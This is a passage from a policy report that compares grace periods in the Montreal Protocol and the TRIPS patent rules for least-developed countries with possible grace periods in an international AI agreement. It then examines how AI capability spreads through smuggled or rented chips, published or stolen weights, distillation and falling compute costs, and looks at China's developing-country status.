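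Both readings seem right. The later schedule was probably needed to secure India's participation, and the countries in that group got it because the other parties had much to lose if they refused to join. Heat was a respectable justification. The concession was acceptable because only ten countries received the extra time and the parties can still shorten it. Zaelke and Osho (2026), in *Climate action whose time is here*, recall that Mostafa Tolba, a former head of UNEP, called the Protocol a "start and strengthen" agreement. The parties can adjust the HFC schedules in the same way as the CFC ones. Ten countries would be too few to block an earlier date in a vote, though the other parties would be reluctant to force one on India.

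### What an AI agreement could borrow

An AI agreement could also have more than two tiers, but it should copy the high-temperature exemption more closely than the list of ten countries. The exemption has a published test for eligibility, covers named equipment and expires unless a country renews it. An AI version might let a state without a qualified model-testing laboratory delay only its model-testing duty for four years. The state would have to give notice a year ahead and report its progress, and independent experts would check whether it still needed the delay. Countries could then get extra time for a practical difficulty without having to threaten to stay out of the agreement.

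Review dates would be useful in an AI agreement for the same reason, but they would have to be much closer together. The Kigali schedules run for three decades, and the panel reviews alternatives to HFCs every five years. Five years would be too long between reviews of a limit on training compute, because algorithms improve so quickly.

The HFC schedules also depend on two conditions that don't hold for AI. Governments can add up different gases because they agree on how much each one warms the climate, but they have no agreed way to convert a model's dangerous abilities into a common unit. Early cuts in richer countries can also make HFC substitutes cheaper for other countries, while no obvious substitute offers a frontier model's abilities without its risks.

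The harm from delay also differs between HFCs and AI. An extra 138 Mt of HFCs causes a fairly predictable amount of warming, so negotiators could estimate the effect of granting India's group more time. One dangerous AI model trained in a country with a later deadline could cause serious harm within months, and cutting that country's allowance afterwards would not make up for it.

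## Patent rules and the extended deadlines for least-developed countries

The ozone treaty's deadlines for developing countries have mostly held, but the deadline for least-developed countries (LDCs) to adopt the world trade rules on patents has been extended three times, from 2006 to 2034. These rules are part of the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), which took effect when the World Trade Organization (WTO) was established in January 1995.

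A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to make, use and sell an invention, usually for 20 years, in return for publishing how it works. Before TRIPS, each country chose what to protect, and many refused patents on medicines to keep prices down. TRIPS requires WTO members to grant patents in nearly all fields of technology and to enforce them through their courts. If a member breaks the rules, another can bring a case and may eventually win the right to raise tariffs in retaliation. Countries must accept TRIPS to join the WTO, so poorer countries took on the patent rules largely to gain access to export markets, though the extended deadlines made the rules easier to accept.

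### The original deadlines and the mailbox

The treaty gave every WTO member one year to prepare, until 1 January 1996. Developing countries could wait until 2000, and until 2005 for product patents in fields they had not previously protected, such as medicines. Least-developed countries (LDCs) had until 1 January 2006. Members declare for themselves whether they are developing countries, but the United Nations decides which are LDCs.

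From 1996, no member could treat foreigners worse than its own citizens, or favour the citizens of one foreign country over those of another. An LDC did not have to grant patents during the delay, but if it did, it had to give foreign inventors the same terms as local ones.

Developing countries also had to accept a standstill clause, which barred them from changing their laws during the delay in ways that made those laws less consistent with TRIPS. The original agreement did not impose this clause on LDCs.

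A delay creates a particular problem for patents, because an invention has to be new when the inventor applies. A drug invented in 1997 would no longer be new in 2005, so a country that began granting drug patents that year would have to refuse it. TRIPS solved this with the "mailbox". From 1995, any member without patents on medicines and farm chemicals had to accept applications and store them. When its delay ended, the member had to judge each application as of its filing date and grant protection for the rest of the 20-year term, which ran from filing. A patent filed in 1997 and granted in 2006 would last until 2017.

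The company could also get exclusive marketing rights while its application was in the mailbox, if it already had a patent and marketing approval in another member. These rights lasted until five years after the country approved the drug for sale or until it decided on the patent, whichever came first. A country could therefore have to give a drug company a temporary monopoly during a period when it was otherwise exempt from protecting drugs.

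India, which did not allow product patents on medicines, told its patent office to store applications for them but did not change its law. The United States brought a case and won in 1997 because applicants could not be sure that an administrative instruction would protect them. India amended its law in 1999. Grace periods often come with interim duties like this one, which other parties can enforce long before the main rule applies.

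### Three extensions for LDCs

Article 66.1 provides that the WTO's TRIPS Council "shall" extend the LDCs' delay when they make a properly reasoned request. This wording gave them a strong claim to more time but left the length and conditions open to negotiation.

In 2005 the LDCs asked for a 15-year extension. *TRIPS transition period for LDCs extended 7.5 years with conditions* (Shashikant, 2005) reports that the United States and some other developed members wanted each country to apply separately. The LDCs got seven and a half years as a group, but had to accept the standstill clause and were asked to submit lists of the help they needed. Rwanda objected that the clause "reduces the spirit of the extension", and Bangladesh and Uganda also objected to it. The clause was hardest on LDCs that had adopted strict patent laws early, because they could not loosen them, while a country with no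 patent law could continue without one.

In 2013 the LDCs asked for an unconditional delay for as long as they remained LDCs. Developed countries opposed this, but Shashikant still judged the result better than the 2005 terms. The new terms replaced the standstill clause with a non-binding statement that LDCs were determined to preserve their progress. The Council for TRIPS's *Extension of the Transition Period under Article 66.1* (2021) repeats this softer language.

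| Decision | What the LDCs requested | New deadline | Could they weaken existing laws? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agreement | | 1 January 2006 | Yes |
| November 2005 | 15 more years | 1 July 2013 | No |
| June 2013 | No deadline while they remained LDCs | 1 July 2021 | Yes, but they stated an intention to preserve progress |
| June 2021 | A delay lasting until 12 years after graduation | 1 July 2034 | Same as 2013 |

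IISD's *WTO Members Endorse Extended TRIPS Transition Period for LDCs* describes the request made before the 2021 decision. All three extensions end early for a country that graduates from LDC status. An LDC that joined in 1995 and never graduates will have had 39 and a half years to comply, compared with 11 under the original agreement. The 2021 decision preserves its right to ask for more time.

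Medicines have a separate delay. In June 2002, during the HIV epidemic, the TRIPS Council gave LDCs until 2016 before they had to protect drug patents or companies' confidential test data, a decision the WTO reprinted in *Doha Round Texts and related documents*. In 2015 Bangladesh asked for more time on behalf of the LDCs, with support from members including Norway, India, China and Brazil. The LDCs also wanted to be freed from the interim duties to keep a "mailbox" for patent applications and to grant exclusive marketing rights, according to Managing IP's *Least developed countries ask for more time for TRIPs*. That November they got an extension until 1 January 2033, and the WTO's General Council waived both duties for the same period.

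### How India and Bangladesh used the time

India had the most to gain from the 2005 deadline for medicines. Its Patents Act of 1970 allowed patents on ways of making a drug but not on the drug itself, so a company could legally copy a foreign medicine if it found another way to make it. In 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a three-drug HIV treatment to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for about $350 per patient per year, when the branded drugs cost more than $10,000 in rich countries.

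Indian companies had been learning to copy drugs for 25 years before TRIPS took effect, so the industry already existed when the grace period began. The grace period gave companies another ten years to copy new drugs and build up exports. Two rules also softened the end of the delay. TRIPS did not require countries to restore protection to inventions already in the public domain, so companies could keep copying older drugs. India's 2005 law also covered drugs that later received a patent through a mailbox application. Companies that had invested in making such a drug before 2005, and were already selling it, could continue in return for a reasonable royalty.

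Bangladesh is the main success among the LDCs. Its companies supply 98 percent of the medicines sold in the country and export to about 100 others, with a third of exports going to other LDCs, according to a UN assessment summarised in *Graduating with Momentum* (Pengelly, 2024). According to the assessment, the TRIPS exemptions were influential in the industry's growth, and losing them could raise medicine prices and production costs.

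As in India, the drug industry in Bangladesh began before the TRIPS delay. A 2021 study listed on the UN's *Bangladesh graduation status* page describes four decades of building up drug production, which puts the start around 1980. In 1982 Bangladesh adopted a drug policy that favoured local manufacturers over foreign ones. The TRIPS delay protected a policy that was already working, and may have been essential to the industry's later growth. But dozens of other LDCs had the same right to copy medicines, and none built an industry on this scale.

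### Why most LDCs gained less

Many LDCs already granted the patents that TRIPS let them refuse. In a 2002 study for a British government commission, Phil Thorpe found that of 30 African LDCs, only Angola and Eritrea did not allow patents on medicines. Some had kept colonial laws. Others belonged to OAPI, an organisation that issues patents under one shared law for its mainly French-speaking African members. To use the delay, an LDC in OAPI would have had to either leave the organisation or persuade the other members to change the law.

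Least-developed countries (LDCs) that joined the WTO later often had to give up much of the extra time, because existing members can demand concessions from applicants. Nepal and Cambodia, which both joined in 2004, promised to apply TRIPS by 2007, and Laos, which joined in 2013, promised to do so by the end of 2016. LDCs that had been members since 1995 kept the later deadlines. Bilateral deals had a similar effect. In 1996, before it joined the WTO, Cambodia signed a trade agreement with the United States that included detailed duties on intellectual property.

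Cambodia kept some of its freedom on medicines. It recognises patents granted by the European Patent Office but excludes those on pharmaceuticals, Pengelly notes.

Few of the LDCs that kept the delay used it to prepare for the rules. In 2013, 17 years after developed members began applying TRIPS, *Transitioning to Intellectual Property* (Hold and Mercurio) found that most LDCs had made no significant progress in implementing it. They had little reason to hurry, because a stronger patent system would have cost their governments money and mostly protected foreign companies. Residents of all the LDCs together filed only 1,634 patent applications in 2018, and foreigners filed 362 of the 402 applications in Bangladesh in 2020.

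### The promise of technology

Article 66.2 of the TRIPS Agreement requires developed countries to give their companies and institutions incentives to transfer technology to LDCs, so that LDCs can build "a sound and viable technological base". A tax break for a company that trains engineers in an LDC would be one example. A government can comply by offering incentives, even if little technology reaches LDCs. Article 67 requires developed countries to help with laws, patent offices and training, but on "mutually agreed terms" and with no fixed budget.

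Pengelly concludes that both kinds of help have fallen far short of what LDCs needed. Nine LDCs have sent the TRIPS Council formal assessments of their needs since 2007, with little result. LDCs spent 0.6 percent of GDP or less on research and development between 2011 and 2017, while developed countries spent around 2 percent.

Under the Montreal Protocol, a Multilateral Fund paid factories to convert, and developing countries stopped making CFCs almost on time. LDCs got no comparable fund for patents and kept asking for more time. The benefits of complying also differed, since every country gains from a thicker ozone layer but an LDC with few inventors gets little from enforcing patents. A patent fund could have paid for examiners and judges and still left governments with little reason to want them.

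### How a country leaves the LDC list

The Committee for Development Policy (CDP), a group of independent experts who advise the UN, reviews the list of LDCs every three years. It uses three criteria: average national income per person, an index of health and education, and an index of vulnerability to economic and environmental shocks. In 2021, a country needed an income of at least $1,222 per person to meet the income criterion for leaving the list.

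To graduate, a country normally has to pass two of the three tests at two reviews in a row. In 2021 it could also qualify on income alone if its income was more than twice the threshold. The committee then recommends graduation to the UN's Economic and Social Council, and the General Assembly makes the final decision. The standard preparatory period is three years, so a country leaves the category at least six years after it first passes. Cambodia and Senegal got five years to prepare and will leave in December 2029, according to the UN's *Cambodia and Senegal scheduled to graduate from the LDC category in 2029*.

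None of the three criteria measures technological capacity, which makes them an odd basis for ending a patent delay allowed under Article 66.1 partly because these countries need a technological base. Pengelly compared the list with a 2022 ranking of innovation in 132 countries. Angola ranked 127th but was due to graduate, while Rwanda and Madagascar, at 105th and 106th, were not yet on the path to graduation. Pengelly recommends adding an indicator of technological capability to the UN's test.

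### Laos graduates, Bangladesh and Nepal get three more years

Bangladesh, Nepal and Laos were due to graduate from LDC status on 24 November 2026. The UN General Assembly had given them five years to prepare instead of three because of the pandemic. Only Laos graduated that day, and the WTO (2026) counts 43 remaining LDCs, 13 of them on the path to graduation. Laos had met all three graduation criteria in 2021 and continued to meet them, according to Xinhua's *Laos graduates from LDC status after decades of development progress* (2026), which summarises an article by a Lao deputy foreign minister and the UN's representative in Laos.

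Bangladesh also easily passed the tests for graduating from least-developed status. Its income was $2,921 per person, against a threshold of $1,346, and it scored 79.4 on health and education, against a minimum of 66 (LightCastle Partners, 2026). But in February 2026, a day after taking office, its new government asked to delay graduation by three years. The government and exporters were worried mainly about losing duty-free access to European markets, though the drug industry also wanted more time.

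The CDP supported an extension if Bangladesh made significant progress on reforms. Local newspapers disagreed about how long an extension the committee wanted. The Daily Star's *LDC graduation* reported that it had recommended an extension to 2029, but The Financial Express' *UN CDP suggests shorter deferral* (2026) quoted its view that "a shorter extension" would be more conducive to a sustainable graduation. The committee also noted that all five previous extensions had been for three years, and on 29 October the General Assembly gave Bangladesh and Nepal three years as well. No country opposed the resolution, according to bdnews24.com's *Bangladesh's LDC graduation deferred by 3 years* (2026). Bangladesh's graduation has moved from 2024 to 2026 and then to 24 November 2029.

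Bangladesh's general patent delay and its medicines delay both end when it graduates from LDC status, so both will end in November 2029 unless the UN postpones its graduation again or the WTO changes the rules. The medicines delay would otherwise last until 2033. Nepal remains eligible for both delays as an LDC, but the extra years are less valuable to it because it promised to apply TRIPS by 2007.

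For Laos, both delays ended on 24 November 2026. Laos had already promised to apply most of TRIPS by the end of 2016, so the main legal change should be on medicines. The LDCs had asked the WTO to let graduating countries keep the patent delay for some years, but the ministerial decision (WTO, 2024) did not include this. It gave graduates three more years of training and of special dispute procedures, under which other members should show restraint before bringing a case. A complaint about Laos's patent law is therefore less likely before late 2029, but Laos has no general right to postpone compliance until then.

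### Which AI duties resemble patent law

To meet patent rules, a graduating LDC needs new laws, trained officials, and customs officers, police and judges who can enforce them. Pengelly doubts that small island states such as Solomon Islands could maintain more than a basic system. AI rules would also require institutions to license large training runs, test models and investigate incidents. Extra time would not solve this problem for AI either if a country is too small to justify its own testing laboratory.

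Patent offices deal with the problem by sharing the work. The European, American and Japanese offices examine around 95 percent of applications worldwide in detail, and other countries rely on their findings to varying degrees. A small state could similarly accept a foreign institute's tests of AI models and report incidents through a regional office. It would still need the power to refuse a model for local reasons, as Cambodia does with patents on medicines. With this help, countries could take on testing duties within a few years.

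An AI agreement could also have a counterpart to the mailbox. A state with a grace period for licensing could still require companies to register large data centres and training runs from the first day, and its regulator could examine them once it was ready. A late patent can still protect an inventor for the rest of its term, but a safety review achieves little once an open-weight model has been released. Registration would therefore work better for data centres and closed models than for open-weight ones.

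A standstill clause makes more sense for AI than it did for patents. Rwanda had good reason to want the freedom to weaken its patent law, because cheaper copies of medicines would help its people, and the harm would mainly be lost sales for foreign companies. But if a state repealed its controls on AI training to attract a developer, it could put people everywhere at risk.

### When repeated extension becomes dangerous

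WTO members could keep extending the LDCs' deadlines because they had little at stake. LDCs produce only about 1.3 percent of world GDP, so drug companies lose few sales there, and each extra year of delay usually costs them about as much as the last. A country can also arrange compensation for patent holders, as India did by requiring companies that kept making patented drugs to pay royalties.

The danger from an uncontrolled frontier model does not depend on the size of the host country's economy, and nobody could reverse a catastrophe by collecting royalties afterwards. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe from activities under a grace period is 1 percent a year. Over the original 11 years that TRIPS gave LDCs, the total chance would be:

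1 − 0.99¹¹ ≈ 10.5%

At a risk of 1 percent a year, the total risk over the 39 and a half years LDCs now have would be about 33 percent. The 1 percent is invented, and the real figure would be far lower for an LDC with no large data centres. But each extension adds to the total risk, even if it looks as reasonable as the one before.

Negotiators could allow countries with little AI extra time to set up testing laboratories and reporting offices, but not to comply with rules on dangerous training runs. TRIPS is a precedent for this division, since it applied its rules against discrimination to LDCs from 1996 but let them delay the rest. Its presumption in favour of extensions would be a poor model for duties that limit serious risks. Any delay to those duties should end on a fixed date unless the parties agree, after an independent review, that a short extension would be safe.

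## How AI capability crosses borders, and what that does to a grace period

The danger of giving one country more time depends on how quickly AI capability moves between countries. CFCs crossed borders in cylinders that customs officers could inspect. AI capability can cross in a shipment of chips, but it can also move as rented computing time, a downloaded file, answers copied from someone else's model, or knowledge in a researcher's head.

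### Smuggled chips

American export controls on AI chips already set different rules for different countries, as different treaty deadlines would. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented from abroad together make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

One disputed case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. The Information reported that about 240,000 banned chips entered China through Chinese companies, citing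 two people who know a Megaspeed executive and say she helped arrange the shipments.

Trade statistics are also consistent with chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. The $3.2 billion gap is not proof of smuggling, because customs services sometimes classify the same goods differently, but it is large enough to justify an investigation.

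Seizures are tiny compared with the gap in the 2024–25 trade figures. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that in June 2026 customs officers stopped 72 servers, worth S$16.7 million (about US$13 million), which the shipper had declared as computer components. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that Malaysia intercepted another shipment, worth $12.2 million, in October. Together, the two shipments equal less than 1 percent of the gap.

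Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate hearing that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company, according to Newsweek. Nvidia had been the most prominent doubter, so the remaining dispute is mostly about how much smuggling takes place.

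Chip smuggling is the slowest of the channels. The chips take days or weeks to arrive, and the buyer still needs a building and a power supply. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026).

The need for electricity also makes smuggling easier to detect. A company in Bangkok reportedly received about $2.5 billion of servers. Grunewald calculates that they would need more than 100 megawatts, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of data-centre capacity, so an inspector could reasonably ask where they were running. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers have also found signs in Chinese AI models that their developers used Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips. These signs appear only after training is over, and they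 would not show whether the developer had smuggled the chips or rented them.

### Rented chips and the American rule of November 2026

Megaspeed also installed Nvidia servers in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. This was generally legal if neither the owner of the chips nor its parent company was headquartered in China. Renting is much faster than smuggling, because the chips are already running and only the results cross the border.

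On 19 November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips bound for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo. The rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing controls by using data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the US government fears that buyers there will pass them on.

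The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the rule's threshold at a total processing performance of 12,000,000, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. One Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. These would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP at the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier. The rule therefore covers customers far too small to train a frontier model, which makes it harder to split a large run among several providers. The rule also combines the processing performance of data centres that work as one system.

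The United States gave data centres that already served such customers until 17 February 2027, or 90 days, to obtain a licence. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries about 40 times as long.

An AI treaty could likewise base duties on where the customer is based as well as where the chips are. If duties depended only on the location of the chips, a company from a state with full duties could avoid them by renting chips in a state with a grace period. Customs officers would not see the rental, but the data centre's owner knows who pays and how much computing they use. Owners can be deceived about who is behind a customer, and the American rule applies only to sellers with "knowledge" of the intended use. A duty to identify large customers would cost fairly little, so there is little reason to let any party delay it.

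### Published model weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with an internet connection can download them the same day. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. It planned to publish the weights within days so that other organisations could run the model on their own chips, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026).

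A public release is easy to detect, but by then it is too late to stop. When the nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, tasks involving offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology, the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM 5.3, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six versions whose users had not yet received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

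The lag between closed and open models determines how soon everyone gets a frontier ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by taking each open model's score on a common index and counting the days since a public closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

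Other measures give longer lags, particularly for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* both compared models on cybersecurity tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on nine public tests and eight private ones. Private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train a model, deliberately or not, on questions from a public test.

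| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

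All of these estimates compare open models with closed models that the public can use. Companies may have better unreleased models, which would make the true lag longer. Even so, every estimate is under a year.

Capability that arrives through one channel can also spread through another. According to Grunewald, financing documents indicate that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, though the company disputes the documents. If they are accurate, smuggled chips may have helped produce a model that anyone can now download.

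### Stolen weights and copied answers

Theft removes even the lag of a few months, because a thief can take a model before its developer releases it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer it in a little over two hours.

There is less public evidence of theft than of smuggling. In February 2023 Meta shared its first Llama model only with approved researchers, and someone posted the weights online about a week later. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage for copying more than 2,000 pages about the company's AI chips and data centres over about a year. The pages did not include a model's weights.

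A company has its best chance of detecting the theft of a model's weights while they are being copied out. If the servers holding the weights can send out only 10 gigabytes a day, copying a terabyte would take 100 days, which gives security staff time to notice. Once the weights are out, a thief who runs the model privately may never be caught. A poorer country that hosts a frontier model during a grace period for security rules would therefore put every other party at risk, so those rules should apply as soon as the model arrives.

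A company can also imitate a model without taking its weights. In distillation, it sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, three Chinese developers, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports strict chip controls, so it has an interest in making the problem look serious, but it also has the account records.

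Distillation needs surprisingly little compute. If each of the 16 million answers contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion. Training a model of 400 billion weights on them once would take:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 7.7 × 10²² FLOP

That is less than a thousandth of a 10²⁶ threshold. The company would first need a capable model to train, so distillation does not replace the original large run. But a threshold that counted each run separately would miss the distillation run, so a treaty should count all the compute that has gone into a model. Developers can look for groups of accounts that ask similar questions at unusual volume, as Anthropic did, but only for models they run themselves, whereas anyone can distil an open-weight model in private.

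### People and published ideas

Ideas are the hardest channel to monitor, and knowing that a capability is possible can be enough for another developer to reproduce it. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 without explaining the method in detail. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, 130 days later and published a paper on how the model was trained. Other researchers were reproducing parts of the method within days.

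Restricting the movement of researchers would not have prevented this. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) found that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's main papers had studied and worked only in China. Most developing countries usually worry instead that their researchers will leave.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning some AI research and checking compliance through interviews and whistleblowers, which might at least uncover a large secret programme. A grace period for such a ban would be particularly hard to justify, because a result published in one exempt country would be available everywhere the same day.

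### Ten years against a few months

Ten years is about 39 times the 93-day lag that Raschka measured, and 12 times the highest estimate in the table. A ten-year grace period that began in December 2016 would be ending now. Its negotiators would have written it before researchers invented the transformer, the design today's language models are based on.

AI costs also fall much faster than the Montreal Protocol's schedules moved. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on a set of AI tests has fallen about 13-fold each year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question, but less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. The decline is fastest just after a model first reaches a score, and after two years it slows to less than fivefold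 a year.

This 13-fold figure refers to the cost of using a model, not of training one. That cost affects how many people can afford an ability once somebody has built it. If a harmful task cost $1 million in computing today, it would cost about $5,900 in two years at that rate.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest equivalent for training. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold fall each year. If chips also deliver 30 percent more computing per dollar each year, the cost of training to that level falls about 3.7-fold annually. Training is therefore getting cheaper much more slowly than use, but still quickly enough to matter within a few years.

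### How a fixed compute threshold weakens

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and a dangerous ability takes 10²⁷ FLOP to produce when governments sign it. If the compute needed halves every *h* months, then after *t* years it will be:

Compute needed = 10²⁷ ÷ 2^(12*t*/*h*)

The table shows the result for the central estimate of eight months and the slowest estimate of 14.

| Years after signing | FLOP needed, halving every 8 months | FLOP needed, halving every 14 months |
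|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 × 10²⁶ | 10 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 5.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 3.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 5 | 5.5 × 10²⁴ | 5.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 10 | 3.1 × 10²² | 2.6 × 10²⁴ |

A company could produce the ability without breaking the limit after about 2.2 years at the central rate, or 3.9 years at the slowest. At either rate, the rule would stop covering the ability it was written to control long before it applied to a country with a ten-year delay. By the end of that delay, ten H100s could do the necessary training in about three months at the central rate.

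The last row is unreliable because the trend may not last that long. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the past improvement came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. Small developers have therefore gained less than the average suggests, and ten chips may never be enough to train an ability that takes a huge run today.

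Lowering the threshold each year would help, but it would soon affect ordinary models. To keep up with the central estimate, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to 4.4 × 10²⁴ after three years, close to Scher and colleagues' estimate of the compute DeepSeek used to train R1. They propose starting much lower, with a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitoring above 10²². They also want limits on research, because they expect models trained within a fixed limit to keep improving. Finke likewise assumes that a compute limit alone would slow progress but not stop it.

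### Where a delay could still be safe

The fastest channels, which are published weights, theft and distillation, can only spread abilities that an existing model already has. The first model with a new ability has usually come from a very large training run. If the AI-producing states kept to a limit, there would be fewer new abilities to copy, and a grace period for a country that could not carry out such runs would add little risk.

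Most countries are in that position. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, leaving 18 percent for all other countries. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips would need about 150 megawatts, which is hard to hide from the electricity supplier. Scher and colleagues think verification is practical because frontier training also takes thousands of expensive chips.

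This concentration is less reassuring over ten years. Companies install about 2.5 times as much new AI computing power each year as they did the year before. At that pace, each year's new chips provide about 1.5 times as much computing power as all earlier ones combined, so a register of chips that was one year out of date would miss about 60 percent of the total. A country with almost no chips when it joined could have a large cluster well before its delay ended. Scher and colleagues think a deal between only the United States and China would hold for perhaps a couple of years before another country caught up. A ten-year exemption for countries with the money to build would last far longer.

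Extra time to set up a testing laboratory is therefore safe only while a country has few chips and cannot quickly get more. Other parties would need to see its register of chips and its records of large rental customers from the start of the grace period to notice when that changes.

The speed of construction also limits the time other parties have to respond. Finke recommends that a state give four months' notice before leaving an AI agreement, because a rival could build a frontier data centre in about that time. The same reasoning applies to a country that starts building one during its grace period. The Montreal Protocol's parties usually consider comparable problems at their next annual meeting. If an AI agreement did the same, the data centre could already be running by the time the parties met.

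## China's developing-country status and frontier AI obligations

Grace periods are safest for countries that have few chips and cannot quickly get more. China has a large stock of chips and trains models that come close to the best American ones, but it calls itself a developing country, and several treaties treat it as one. If an AI agreement used those treaties' definition, China could qualify for the same grace period as Nepal or Togo.

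### How China qualifies under each treaty

China's status rests on a different test in each regime, and so do the benefits that come with it.

| | Why China counts as a developing country | What the status has meant for China | How the status could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, CFCs | It used less than 0.3 kg per person | Freeze in 1999, phase-out in 2010, money from the Multilateral Fund | At China's request |
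| Kigali Amendment, HFCs | It was already an Article 5 party | Freeze in 2024, 80 percent cut by 2045 | At China's request |
| UN climate convention | It is not on the 1992 list of industrialised countries | No limit on emissions under the Kyoto Protocol | A change to the list that China approves |
| World Trade Organization | It says it is one | Some longer deadlines and lighter duties | A new declaration by China |

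The ozone test shows how a country can be a leading producer and still qualify easily. China made about 44,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1996, when it had roughly 1.2 billion people:

44,000,000 kg ÷ 1,200,000,000 people ≈ 0.037 kg per person

That is about an eighth of the limit, although China made 44 percent of all the CFCs produced by Article 5 parties that year. The calculation uses production in place of consumption, which would add imports and subtract exports, and it leaves out halons, which counted towards the limit. Neither shortcut changes the result much, because China's reported consumption of CFCs and halons in 1989 was also about 0.04 kilograms per person. To exceed the limit in 1996, China would have had to consume more than 360,000 tonnes, over three times what all Article 5 parties produced. The limit applied to consumption per person, even though the damage to the ozone layer depended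 on total consumption.

The Kigali Amendment used the ozone treaty's existing list of developing countries, so China did not have to qualify again. China accepted the earlier group's schedule, while India and the Gulf states held out for the later one.

The climate convention lists the industrialised countries in an annex, and China is not among them. The Kyoto Protocol therefore set no limit on China's emissions, which became the largest in the world in the mid-2000s. The 2015 Paris Agreement made the annex less important by asking every party to set its own target, but developed countries still have the main duty to provide money.

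World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements contain no legal definition of a developing country, so members can declare their own status, according to *China renounces special and differential treatment as a developing country*, a commentary from Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium. The Standard's *China will not seek new WTO special and differential treatment* reports that the agreements have about 150 provisions that favour developing members.

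Declaring itself a developing country does not guarantee a new WTO member the benefits of that status, because existing members negotiate the terms when a country joins. China joined in December 2001 and had to apply the TRIPS patent rules in full immediately. It got a compromise on farm subsidies, which lets it give certain kinds of support worth up to 8.5 percent of the value of production, compared with 5 percent for developed members and 10 percent for most developing ones.

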